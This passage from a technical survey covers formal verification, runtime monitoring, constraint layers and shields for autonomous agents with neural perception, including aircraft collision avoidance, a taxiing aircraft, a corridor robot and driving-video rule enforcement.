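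The setup also fixes the initial advisory, so the networks cannot affect the altitudes until the second step. The completed checks in the two harder columns therefore cover at most two rounds of advisories. The researchers acknowledge that scalability is a challenge and that their evaluation shows only that "small systems can feasibly be verified". They defend short horizons by arguing that bugs often appear within a few steps. That is a good reason to use the tool for finding bugs, but five seconds is only a fifth of the time before these aircraft meet.

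The 2021 experiment gives stronger support to the view that the loop matters. It used one advised aircraft, an intruder in level flight and smaller networks, with five hidden layers of 20 units. One property required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after three seconds. VenMAS found a run that violated it even though the system advised the pilot to climb at every step. The reported final state and the equations of motion determine the rest of the run:

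| Second | Intruder relative to ownship (ft) | Ownship's climb rate (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129.0 | −22.5 |
| 1 | −110.5 | −14.5 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | −97.7 | 1.7 |

Climbing was the right response to an intruder below, so every advisory could have passed if checked on its own. The violation occurred because the ownship was already descending too fast for the pilot's acceleration to stop it in time. It was not a near-collision, because the two aircraft still had 22 seconds before they lost horizontal separation and the ownship had begun to climb. VenMAS proved that the ownship met the requirement at every step up to ten when it started from the slowest initial descent, 19.5 feet per second.

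This experiment comprised 120 checks, covering 12 descent rates and up to ten steps. The single-program version completed 110 of them in under three seconds. The slow ones had starts near the boundary between safe and unsafe; one took 29 minutes and another exceeded the one-hour limit. In a separate test, an agent crossed a three-by-three grid of slippery ice. VenMAS proved that the agent avoids both holes for up to ten moves, but also that it is not guaranteed to reach the goal.

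### Agents with memory and properties without a time limit

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, returned to properties with no time limit. The general problem is still undecidable, but their tool can settle some cases. One method is to find an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system never leaves. If the property holds throughout the set, it always holds. For the robot that advances one metre per turn, the distances of at least half a metre form an invariant. To refute a claim that an agent eventually reaches its goal, the tool looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal, because the agent could repeat that loop forever.

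The agents in this work are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. These numbers serve as the agent's belief state, but they have no names, and the specifications refer only to the environment. Memory also makes loose bounds more damaging. In one example from the paper, a stored value z starts at 0 and changes according to

z′ = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z )

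where x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic finds that the first inner term is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so it allows z to reach 1, then 2, then 3. In fact the first term never exceeds the second, and z stays at 0 for ever. The tool tries quick bounds of this kind first. If they fail, it uses an exact mixed-integer program, in which the bounds still help by fixing some of the switches.

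The researchers trained networks to balance a pole on a simulated cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved that the pole stays balanced indefinitely under each of four limits on its angle, taking less than 12 seconds per limit. A network with one layer of 16 units failed all four checks. With one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out at 10,000 seconds. In a simulated moon landing, the tool took 396 seconds to check the lander's tilt after ten steps, while the best earlier method took 1,392. These results partly answer the objection about short horizons, but the networks are still tiny, and the proofs apply to piecewise-linear approximations of the simulated physics.

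*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) is a separate extension that removes the limit on the number of agents. It reduces a system with arbitrarily many agents to one with a bounded number, which existing methods can check.

### Beliefs as probabilities

An agent that keeps only its latest percept cannot represent doubt about it. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, give the agent a belief state that assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world. Their model is a neuro-symbolic partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the network's output, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. After action a and percept o, the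 new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(s′ | b, a) / P(o | b, a) if the network outputs o in state s′, and 0 otherwise.

The numerator is the probability of reaching s′ according to the old belief b, and the denominator is the probability of receiving percept o. So the agent discards the states in which the network would have given a different output and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

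Suppose the corridor robot assigns a 70% chance to the way ahead being empty, 20% to a standing worker and 10% to a crouching one. Its network always detects standing workers but always misses crouching ones. After the percept clear(ahead), the chance of an empty corridor rises to 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, and that of a crouching worker to 12.5%. An ordinary belief base would just contain clear(ahead), whereas this robot can account for the workers its network misses, provided that somebody has identified that failure.

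Yan and colleagues do this by computing the regions of the state space in which a ReLU network gives each output. Their algorithm then searches for a strategy with a high expected reward and calculates lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value. They applied it to car parking and aircraft collision avoidance. The result differs from a VenMAS proof because a strategy with a high expected reward may still carry some risk of collision.

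*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), by the same group, adds an adversary and extends the fully observable games of *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022). In one case study, a car approaches a crossing and a network classifies a pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The algorithm often found a safe strategy for the car, but from one starting point the network recognised the pedestrian's intention much later, and the researchers could not produce a strategy that was always safe. In another case study, a pursuer with a poorly trained network kept misjudging its own position, and the evader exploited the errors. Both results show how a network's errors affect the agent's performance, which cannot be learned from the network's accuracy alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the method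 requires a lot of computation.

### Replacing the numbers with images

The networks described so far take a few numbers as input. VerticalCAS takes altitudes, climb rates and a time, and the pedestrian network takes two pairs of coordinates. The corridor robot has a camera, so verifying its loop also requires the link from positions to pixels described earlier. Recent work tries to supply that link.

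*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a method that separates a scene into objects, calculates how each object's pixels can change as it moves, and combines the results into linear bounds on every pixel. A verifier can then follow the whole loop from state to image to action. The tests used three standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, whose scenes are much simpler than a corridor with people in it.

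Another approach measures the perception errors instead of modelling the camera. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and uses sample data to calculate an error bound for each region that holds with a chosen probability. The verifier then assumes only that the error stays within the bound. The case studies include a simulated car that estimates its state from images and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The method can handle perception networks that are too large to analyse exactly, but its guarantee is statistical and depends on representative samples. Verification can also take too long to be practical when the analysis branches, because each branch needs a separate check.

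*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model to generate the observations, like the taxiing benchmark described earlier. It divides the starting states into cells and bounds everything the system could do from each one. A cell counts as verified if all of that behavior meets the specification. If the tool finds a violation, it marks the whole cell unsafe, even though some states in it may be safe. The method builds on existing verifiers for single networks, so progress on those should carry over to verifying the loop. In both cases, a proof covers only what the learned model can generate.

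*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and other physical AI systems, concludes that verification still lacks meaningful abstractions to connect neural perception with symbolic reasoning. It recommends that components exchange structured symbols with clear meanings, and that verification methods track the symbols' uncertainty and assumptions as they pass between components.

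## The view that decisions should be verified for every possible belief

Dennis and colleagues (2013) leave the network out of the proof. They argue that the most important thing to establish about an autonomous system is that its agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. This property depends only on the agent's program and the beliefs it might hold. The proof is the same whether those beliefs come from a thermometer or a model with billions of parameters, so it avoids the limits on network size that restrict the other methods.

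In many of the systems this view concerns, the agent takes over from a human pilot or operator, and engineers already trust the underlying control system. It is then natural to ask whether the agent would decide as a competent operator would, given the same information. People judge human operators in a similar way. An accident inquiry treats a pilot who knowingly descended too low differently from one whose altimeter was wrong, and in the second case it looks for the fault in the altimeter.

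Luckcuck and colleagues build on this in their 2022 architecture for hazardous environments. All sensor information passes through the BDI agent and an "Explainer", which stores the readings, the resulting beliefs and the plans they triggered. Suppose a rover in a nuclear waste store sets off for one waypoint and diverts to another. If the operator asks why, the rover can report that its sensors indicated an obstacle and show the image. The operator can then see whether the obstacle was real. The paper presents a design that has not yet been implemented.

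### From what happens to what the agent believes

A safety requirement usually has the form

□ ¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad

and describe the new formula as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Strictly, that description fits a different formula, □ ¬B bad. The two come apart when the agent has no opinion. If the corridor robot's camera fails and its belief base contains neither clear(ahead) nor person(ahead), the robot never believes that a person is ahead, so the weaker formula holds. But it does not believe that the way is free of people either, so the stronger one fails. The stronger formula is the better safety requirement, because it does not count ignorance as safety. In AJPF, only a simple statement can follow B, so the programmer has to express "not bad" as a positive belief such as clear(ahead).

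Requirements about progress change in the same way. "Something good eventually happens" (◇ good) becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened" (◇ B good).

Theorists continue to extend the logics for such properties. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) adds belief, preference and intention to computation tree logic, which can express that a property holds in some possible future or in every possible future. The paper proves that the logic is decidable and gives a model-checking algorithm for it.

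### Every combination of percepts

The proof has to cover whatever the agent might come to believe, so the checker must supply beliefs whether or not they are true. The researchers first list the percepts that can reach the agent. Then, each time the agent requests percepts, the checker branches and tries every combination. A cruise control agent that Dennis and colleagues wrote has four percepts: the distance to the car in front is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each step. Dennis and colleagues kept the combinations in which the driver presses both pedals, noting that a broken sensor could send contradictory information.

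Their largest example was a satellite that has to take the middle position in a line of satellites. A separate program, the "abstraction engine", turns continuous readings such as fuel pressure into statements such as broken(x), which means the thruster for the x direction has failed. The researchers could therefore get the list of possible percepts from that program's code. The table shows three of their checks, which each also assume that some operations succeed, such as calculating a route.

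| Percepts that could vary | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and route | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Position, route and a fault in one thruster | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Position, route and faults in three thrusters | It is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The checks found faults that earlier tests in simulation and on physical test satellites had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan for when a thruster it had repaired reported a fault again. The researchers added plans for such cases.

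Checking every combination has limits in practice. For the second row, the researchers wanted to include faults in all three thrusters, but the extra conditions made the property's automaton too large to build in reasonable time. They also assumed, for simplicity, that reasoning takes no time, so they let percepts change only when the agent acts. The proof therefore does not cover a fault that appears while the agent is deliberating.

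Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, include the environment in the formal model as an automaton that can move from each state to any of several others, and the checker follows all of these moves. Their example is a drone that searches an area and must never return to base in harsh weather. The first design failed in two ways. If the drone had already detected an object when the weather turned harsh, it could abandon parking halfway and fly home. And if the weather changed just after a detection, the plan for returning did not account for the change. The corrected design passed verification, with 282 states instead of 167.

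The paper describes this as checking all possible environments, but the check covers only those that the automaton allows. In the drone's automaton, harsh weather ends only after the drone has waited. The agent's beliefs are also an exact copy of the environment's state, so its perception is never wrong. Dennis and colleagues do not restrict percepts in this way, because their check does not require percepts to match the facts.

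### Assumptions about the world

Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". They doubt that any method can provide certainty about effects, since a proof about the real world has to rest on a model of it. They object that detailed models place assumptions deep inside the code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. They prefer to write each assumption as a separate formula and derive a stronger conclusion from it.

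The search-and-rescue robot shows how this works. Model checking established that if the robot never believes it sees a human, then for every square of the search grid it eventually believes that it has been there. To conclude that the robot will actually find the human, they add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a given square exactly when it is.
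- The human stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human. By the model-checking result, it eventually believes it is in the human's square. By the second assumption it is there, and by the third the human is there too. The first assumption then implies that the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. So at some moment the robot believes it sees the human, and by the first assumption it is right. An automatic prover confirmed the argument for a three-by-three grid. If the human can move, the argument fails, because the robot might always search the wrong square.

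This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one proves that a part of a system behaves well provided the rest meets a stated assumption. It also lets different tools handle different parts. Loos and colleagues had used a prover for continuous motion to show that cars do not collide if each one follows certain rules, including a formula for the safe distance. Dennis and colleagues then proved that their cruise control agent obeys one of these rules:

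□( A(car, accelerate) ⇒ B(car, safe) )

If the belief "safe" is always correct, the two results can be combined, but only partly, because a moving car that is too close must also brake, and this property only forbids it to accelerate.

The assumption that beliefs are correct is hard to justify for a learned component. For the corridor robot, it means that the classifier outputs clear(ahead) only when no one is there, which nobody can prove. Dennis and colleagues concede that a guarantee of correct sensor data is very unlikely. They hope eventually to prove statements that include rates, for example that if sensors and actions each work 98% of the time, then 97% of the time the agent avoids believing that it is in a bad state.

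### One specification for the proof and the monitor

Assumptions can also make a check feasible by ruling out some combinations of percepts, but the proof no longer applies if one of those combinations occurs in reality. To address this risk, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use software that turns the same written assumptions into both an environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor. The monitor is a program that watches the running system and reports any event that breaks an assumption.

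The user writes the assumptions in restricted English, using three kinds of rule. A "when" rule means that one belief occurs only while another holds, for instance that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. A "before" rule fixes an order, and a "cause" rule means that an action always produces a certain belief. The monitor tracks which events the rules allow next.

The researchers tried this on a newer version of the cruise control agent and on a simulation of the Curiosity Mars rover.

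| Agent | Every combination of percepts | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The property for the car was that, once it has believed the distance to be safe, it will always eventually either believe so again or brake. This partly supplies the missing rule about braking, though "eventually" sets no deadline.

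They then changed the program so that the car no longer overrides its driver. The property no longer held in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can prevent the car from ever braking. It still held under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could cause a crash. The monitor logged an error when the driver accelerated unsafely, but it did not stop the car.

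In the rover simulation, the researchers made the camera mast fail to open. Under the rules, the command to open it causes the belief mast(open), so the monitor waited for that belief. It reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. Because the rules contain no time limits, the monitor could not distinguish a failed mast from one still opening until another event arrived. Checking an event took about 0.5 milliseconds for the car and 0.68 for the rover, which is fast enough for most robots.

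These monitors record only the agent's actions and when its beliefs are added or removed. They can detect that the driver accelerated while the agent did not believe it was safe, but not that a belief was false if the sequence of events looks normal. They therefore could not check the rescue proof's assumption that the sensors are correct.

These monitors also need named percepts, which some newer robots lack because their controllers work directly on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts an image. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing temporal rules over conditions on the embeddings themselves, such as a rule that a gripper holding an object does not drop it before reaching the deposit box. This extends monitoring to systems without a belief base, but the meaning of "holding an object" again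 depends on a learned representation.

### Deriving the assumption for a taxiing aircraft

People wrote the assumptions in the work described so far, but Păsăreanu and colleagues have a computer derive one for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, receives a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

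The researchers split the system into two parts. M₁ consists of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ of the camera and the network. If M₁ satisfies the safety property P whenever an assumption A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P. They look for the weakest assumption, the one that forbids nothing unnecessarily. For every possible perception system N,

N satisfies A ⇔ M₁ and N together satisfy P

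The coarsest version of their model is small enough to work through by hand. It divides the taxiway into a left, a centre and a right strip, with the centre strip extending 2.7 metres to each side of the line. The heading is left, straight or right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. There are thus nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands, so several estimates have the same effect:

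| Command | Estimates that produce it (strip, heading) |
|---|---|
| Go straight | centre, straight; left, right; right, left |
| Turn right | left, straight; left, left; centre, left |
| Turn left | right, straight; right, right; centre, right |

The aircraft starts in the centre strip, heading straight. The next table applies the model's rules of motion from that state. A dash marks a command that would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.

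| True strip and heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Centre, straight | Left, left | Right, right |
| Left, left | – | – | Left, straight |
| Left, straight | Left, straight | – | Centre, right |
| Centre, right | Right, right | Centre, straight | – |
| Right, right | – | Right, straight | – |
| Right, straight | Right, straight | Centre, left | – |
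| Centre, left | Left, left | – | Centre, straight |

Every row has at least one safe command, so the aircraft never reaches a position from which a violation is unavoidable. The weakest assumption is therefore the table with its dashes removed. In each row, the network may output any estimate whose command leads to another row. This assumption has seven states, which agrees with the result the researchers' algorithm computed from a 99-state model of M₁.

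The assumption allows harmless mistakes. If the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, it must turn left. The correct report from the network is "right, right", but "right, straight" and "centre, right" are equally acceptable. The researchers also extract such rules for single images, which engineers can use to test the network without a sequence of images. Their industrial partner uses these rules to help work out the network's requirements.

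In larger models, the algorithm must also work backwards from the violations through changes that perception cannot prevent. If the same sequence of estimates could leave the aircraft in several states, the algorithm forbids any next estimate that would be unsafe in at least one of them. In the finest model, with 101 strips, M₁ had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 81.5 seconds. The assumption had 301 states because there are 101 × 3 = 303 combinations of strip and heading, and the aircraft cannot reach two of them. It cannot be in the leftmost strip heading right, because it would have had to come from further left, and it cannot be in the rightmost strip heading left for the same reason.

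### What the taxiing monitor can guarantee

The researchers cannot prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they use the assumption as a monitor. The monitor starts in the first row of the table, moves to a new row with each estimate, and stops the system if an estimate would lead to a dash. It needs no second sensor because the starting position and the commands so far determine the row.

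This convenience depends on a model of motion in which every command has exactly one result. The monitor can therefore always track the aircraft's position, and a controller with the same table could steer without a camera. A real aircraft needs the camera because wind, tyres and brakes make its motion less predictable, and then the monitor may be in the wrong row. If the camera freezes on an image of the centre line, the estimate "centre, straight" will always satisfy the assumption, even though the real aircraft may slowly drift off the taxiway. The researchers could let each command have several possible results, but the assumption would become stricter. They point out that there may be no assumption about the estimates alone that keeps a system safe.

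They also measured how often the monitor would intervene. They ran the network on 11,108 images to find out how often it mistakes one strip or heading for another, and put these error rates into a probabilistic version of the model. They confirmed with a model checker that the system with the monitor never violates either safety requirement. But the probability that the monitor stops the system tends to 1 as the run gets longer. This happened with both versions of the network they tried, though more slowly with the more accurate one.

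The published error rates show why. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network reports a left heading 30.4% of the time, so the chance of an unnecessary right turn from the starting position is about 29%. That turn puts the aircraft in the right strip, heading right. Only a left turn is safe there, but the network's estimate leads to a different command about 26% of the time. Including the much smaller risk on the left side, the chance that the monitor stops the aircraft at the second estimate is 7.7%. The coarse model probably overstates this chance, because in it a single turn moves the aircraft from the centre strip to an outer one. But if there is always some chance of a stop within the next few steps, the chance of avoiding one approaches zero as the run gets longer.

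### What happens when a monitor trips

In the taxiing model, a run ends when the monitor stops the system, so no violation can occur after that point. A real aircraft is still on the taxiway, possibly moving, and something has to control it. The guarantee is therefore limited by the quality of the fallback behaviour that takes over when an assumption fails.

According to *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a fallback requires a monitor, which should distinguish between an assumption that holds, one that has failed and one whose status is unknown because evidence is missing, out of date or ambiguous. Failing to detect a violation does not prove that the assumption holds. The monitor must also act in time. An assumption that held at the last check may fail before the next action finishes, so prevention needs a safety margin or a limit on how fast conditions can change. The taxiing monitor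 is well placed to act in time because it can examine each estimate before the controller acts on it. The rover's monitor detected the jammed mast one command late, so it could not have prevented an accident that depended on the mast.

The fallback's guarantee must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If an aircraft's monitor has rejected the network's estimates, the aircraft cannot rely on the same network to steer back to the centre line. Stopping is often the best choice, and usually would be for the corridor robot, but *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* warns against assuming that stopping or asking for approval is always safe. A drone in flight would fall if it switched off its motors, and a stationary aircraft may block a runway.

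*Safe-ROS* (2025) presents an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings in which a BDI agent itself serves as the safety function. The researchers check this agent with AJPF against formal safety requirements. The method suits a small agent with few percepts, because the checker can try every combination of them. The percepts must still be true when the agent relies on them. If the corridor robot's safety agent took clear(ahead) from the same classifier as the main agent, both would miss the same worker. A bumper or a laser rangefinder would give the safety agent evidence that does not depend on the classifier.

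## The view that symbolic constraints should limit what a learned component can output

Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules, accept that a perception network has no complete specification. They write down the facts they do know about its outputs and make the outputs satisfy those facts. For example, nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, but it is easy to state that a corridor with a person in it is not clear.

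Such facts can exclude most possible outputs. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for a collection of driving videos in which each detected object can have any combination of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "red traffic light" or "turn left". The rules refer only to labels, not to pixels, and most of them forbid two labels from occurring together. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green. Of the 2⁴¹ possible label combinations, about 2.2 trillion, the rules allow 4,985,868, or one in 441,000.

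Agent researchers call the practice of building written rules into a learned component symbolic knowledge injection. BDI agents suit it because some of the rules already exist as program text, such as the corridor robot's rule that clear(ahead) and person(ahead) cannot both hold. Injection removes such conflicts before the percepts reach the belief revision function. (Applying the rules to the stored beliefs is a separate proposal.)

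Suppose the robot's classifier now gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds a belief whenever the score exceeds 0.5. If an image scores 0.60 for person and 0.55 for clear, the agent adds both beliefs, and plan 1 sends the robot towards the worker. An engineer could prevent this by using the rule as a penalty during training, as an extra layer on the network's output, or as a shield that blocks forbidden actions.

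### A penalty during training

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced the best-known penalty. Treat each score as the probability that its label is true, and imagine drawing the labels at random with those probabilities. The semantic loss is

−log P(the labels drawn satisfy the rule)

For the image above, the chance of drawing both labels is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.67, and the penalty is −ln 0.67 = 0.40. If training lowers the clear score to 0.10, the penalty falls to −ln 0.94 = 0.06. Lowering the person score would also reduce the penalty, so the network still needs labelled images to learn which score is wrong.

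A penalty applies the rules only during training, so it adds no computation at run time but cannot guarantee that the network's outputs obey them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that the network would have to reach a penalty of exactly zero in training, and that even this might not carry over to new images. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested related penalties, which give each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, on six video detectors. Accuracy often rose, but the number of predictions that broke a rule never fell significantly.

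### A layer that rules out violations

A constraint layer changes the scores before any other part of the agent reads them. For the rule "person implies not clear", the new clear score is

min(clear, 1 − person) = min(0.55, 1 − 0.60) = 0.40

Only the person score is now above 0.5, so the agent adds only person(ahead) and the robot stops. For any image, a person score above 0.5 keeps the clear score below 0.5, because the layer limits the clear score to at most 1 − person. This proof takes one line however large the network is, but it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, scores of 0.40 for person and 0.60 for clear would pass through the layer unchanged, and the agent would add both beliefs.

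"Person implies not clear" is logically the same rule as "clear implies not person". A layer built from the second wording would lower the "person" score to min(0.60, 1 − 0.55) = 0.45 and leave "clear" at 0.55, and the robot would move. Both layers satisfy the rule on every image, so the engineer has to decide which score to lower. In the corridor, it should be the "clear" score.

When many rules interlock, the layer must also avoid setting some labels in a way that leaves no allowed value for another. The layer in *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) sets the labels one at a time, in an order the user chooses, and gives each the highest-scoring value that the rules still allow. Suppose the rules are "the way is clear or an object blocks it" and "every object is a person or a crate". If the layer has already rejected "clear", "person" and "crate", the first rule requires "object"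 to be true and the second requires it to be false. To prevent this, a program works out what the rules jointly imply before deployment. Here they imply "clear, person or crate", so the layer cannot reject all three. In the worst case, this preparation takes time exponential in the number of earlier labels that the rules tie to a single later one, so it can still be impractical when the rules are densely connected.

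Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the video game *Warcraft II*, where a network must mark the route with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite corner. The table gives results for maps of 30 by 30 squares.

| Method | Valid paths | Cheapest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained with the layer, which is then removed | 9.4% | 5.7% |
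| Layer added to a finished network | 100% | 11.5% |
| Layer used in training and afterwards | 100% | 12.1% |

Two older kinds of layer with the same guarantee exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. One of them, CCN+, clamps each score into a permitted range, much as in the corridor calculation. Once its layer was removed, the network went back to producing mostly invalid paths, so it had not learned the rules. The layer worked almost as well when added to a network that had already been trained, so an engineer could add one to an existing classifier without retraining it. The software package *PiShield* (2024) likewise offers layers for use during training, afterwards or both. But almost nine in ten of the valid paths were not the easiest to travel. The rules require a connected path to the goal but don't include how hard each square is to cross.

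### What enforcement does to accuracy

All six detectors that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested on the driving videos broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, and the figure reached 99% when the threshold for assigning a label was 0.9. These figures overstate how often the detectors contradicted themselves, because an object with no labels also breaks the two rules that require every object to have a type and everything except a traffic light to have a location. A high threshold leaves many labels unassigned, so missing labels probably account for much of the 99%. Still, every detector sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

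To correct a prediction, the researchers used a solver that finds a set of label changes that satisfies all 243 rules. One version changes as few labels as possible. The weighted version minimizes the total weight of the changes, where a change has more weight if the detector is generally reliable on that label and confident about it in this case. The table gives the detectors' frame mean average precision, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and labels with few false alarms. "Penalty" refers to one of the three training penalties they tried.

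| Detector | No rules | Penalty only | Fewest changes | Weighted changes | Penalty and weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

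Changing as few labels as possible made every detector slightly less accurate. Weighted changes did not reduce accuracy and added at most 0.18 points. Most of the larger gains in the last column come from the penalty, which does not guarantee that the output satisfies the constraints. The researchers reported each method at the settings that gave its best result, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little. On these videos, guaranteeing that the output satisfied the constraints had little effect on accuracy.

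Weights that suit accuracy can be wrong for safety. Suppose the corridor robot's classifier has a reliability of 0.7 on person and 0.9 on clear. The penalty would be 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 for removing person(ahead) and 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 for removing clear(ahead). The solver would remove person(ahead) because its penalty is lower, and the robot would move.

The driving rules are also logically easy. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) call them very simple in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, and offer a program that generates learning tasks with rules of adjustable difficulty. With two random rules per output label, a solver that finds the nearest permitted output raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and a CCN+ layer raised it by 1.0. With four rules per label, the solver still raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but the layer lowered it by 1.6.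 Buleshnyi et al. suggest that the layer does worse because it corrects labels one by one instead of searching for the best overall change.

In the same experiments, a network that was not given the rules did better than both. It predicts the labels in sequence, taking the earlier ones into account. With two rules per label, it gained 7.5 points and broke the rules in 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the basic network. The solver's gain also fell from 6.1 points with 400 training examples to 1.7 with 16,000, so accuracy is a weak reason to enforce rules when data are plentiful. The guarantee is a better one, since a robot that processes ten images a second would break a rule about every nine seconds at a rate of 1.1%. Buleshnyi and colleagues propose combining the sequential network with the solver.

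### Shields for actions and plans

Constraint layers restrict outputs one moment at a time, but an action that is harmless now can make an accident unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a shield placed between a learning agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

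A program computes the shield in advance from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. It treats the situation as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows, and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield then permits exactly the actions that lead to those states.

One of their examples is a tank that must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres and a tank at 94 could reach 100. Within such limits, the agent can learn to save energy.

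Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, given the model, the shield enforces the requirement whatever the agent has learned and blocks only unsafe actions. The shield must stay in place after training because an agent may keep choosing unsafe actions even if it was punished for each blocked one.

Both proofs depend on a model that includes everything the environment can do. If the environment is observed to depart from the model, their construction counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield then permits every action. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model allows, the shield would stop restricting the valve as soon as the readings revealed the leak. A real system would need a fallback for that case, like the one the taxiing aircraft uses when its monitor trips. Researchers have since looked for less absolute guarantees, for instance in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety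 in MDPs* (2026).

Shields are most useful to a BDI agent whose plans come from a learned component. If a learned planner proposes "move" while person(ahead) is in the corridor robot's belief base, a shield can substitute "stop". This restores the protection that the guards provided when a programmer wrote the plans. Like a safety agent that relies on the same classifier, the shield does not help if the classifier has missed the worker.

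Engineers can similarly restrict the plans that a language model writes. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes algorithms that give zero probability to any output that would break a given grammar. An engineer could write a grammar in which the word "move" can appear only directly after the test "if clear(ahead)". Every plan the model wrote would then include this test before each move, so the proof that the robot moves only when it believes the way is clear would hold for all of them, without anyone having to analyse the model's billions of parameters. However, the grammar could not ensure that the plan is good.

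### Reasoning shortcuts

A constraint layer guarantees a relation between labels, but the labels are only names engineers give to a network's outputs. In many neurosymbolic systems, the training data contain the correct final decision for each image but no information about the concepts behind it, so the network has to learn what each concept means from the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which the network makes correct decisions and its outputs satisfy every rule, but it has learned the wrong meanings for its concepts.

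The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data show only whether the car should stop, so a network that has swapped the two concepts still makes the right decision every time. The mistake becomes visible when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Output of the swapped network | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
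|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Drives on |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops | Stops unnecessarily |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stops |
| Neither | Neither | Drives on | Drives on |

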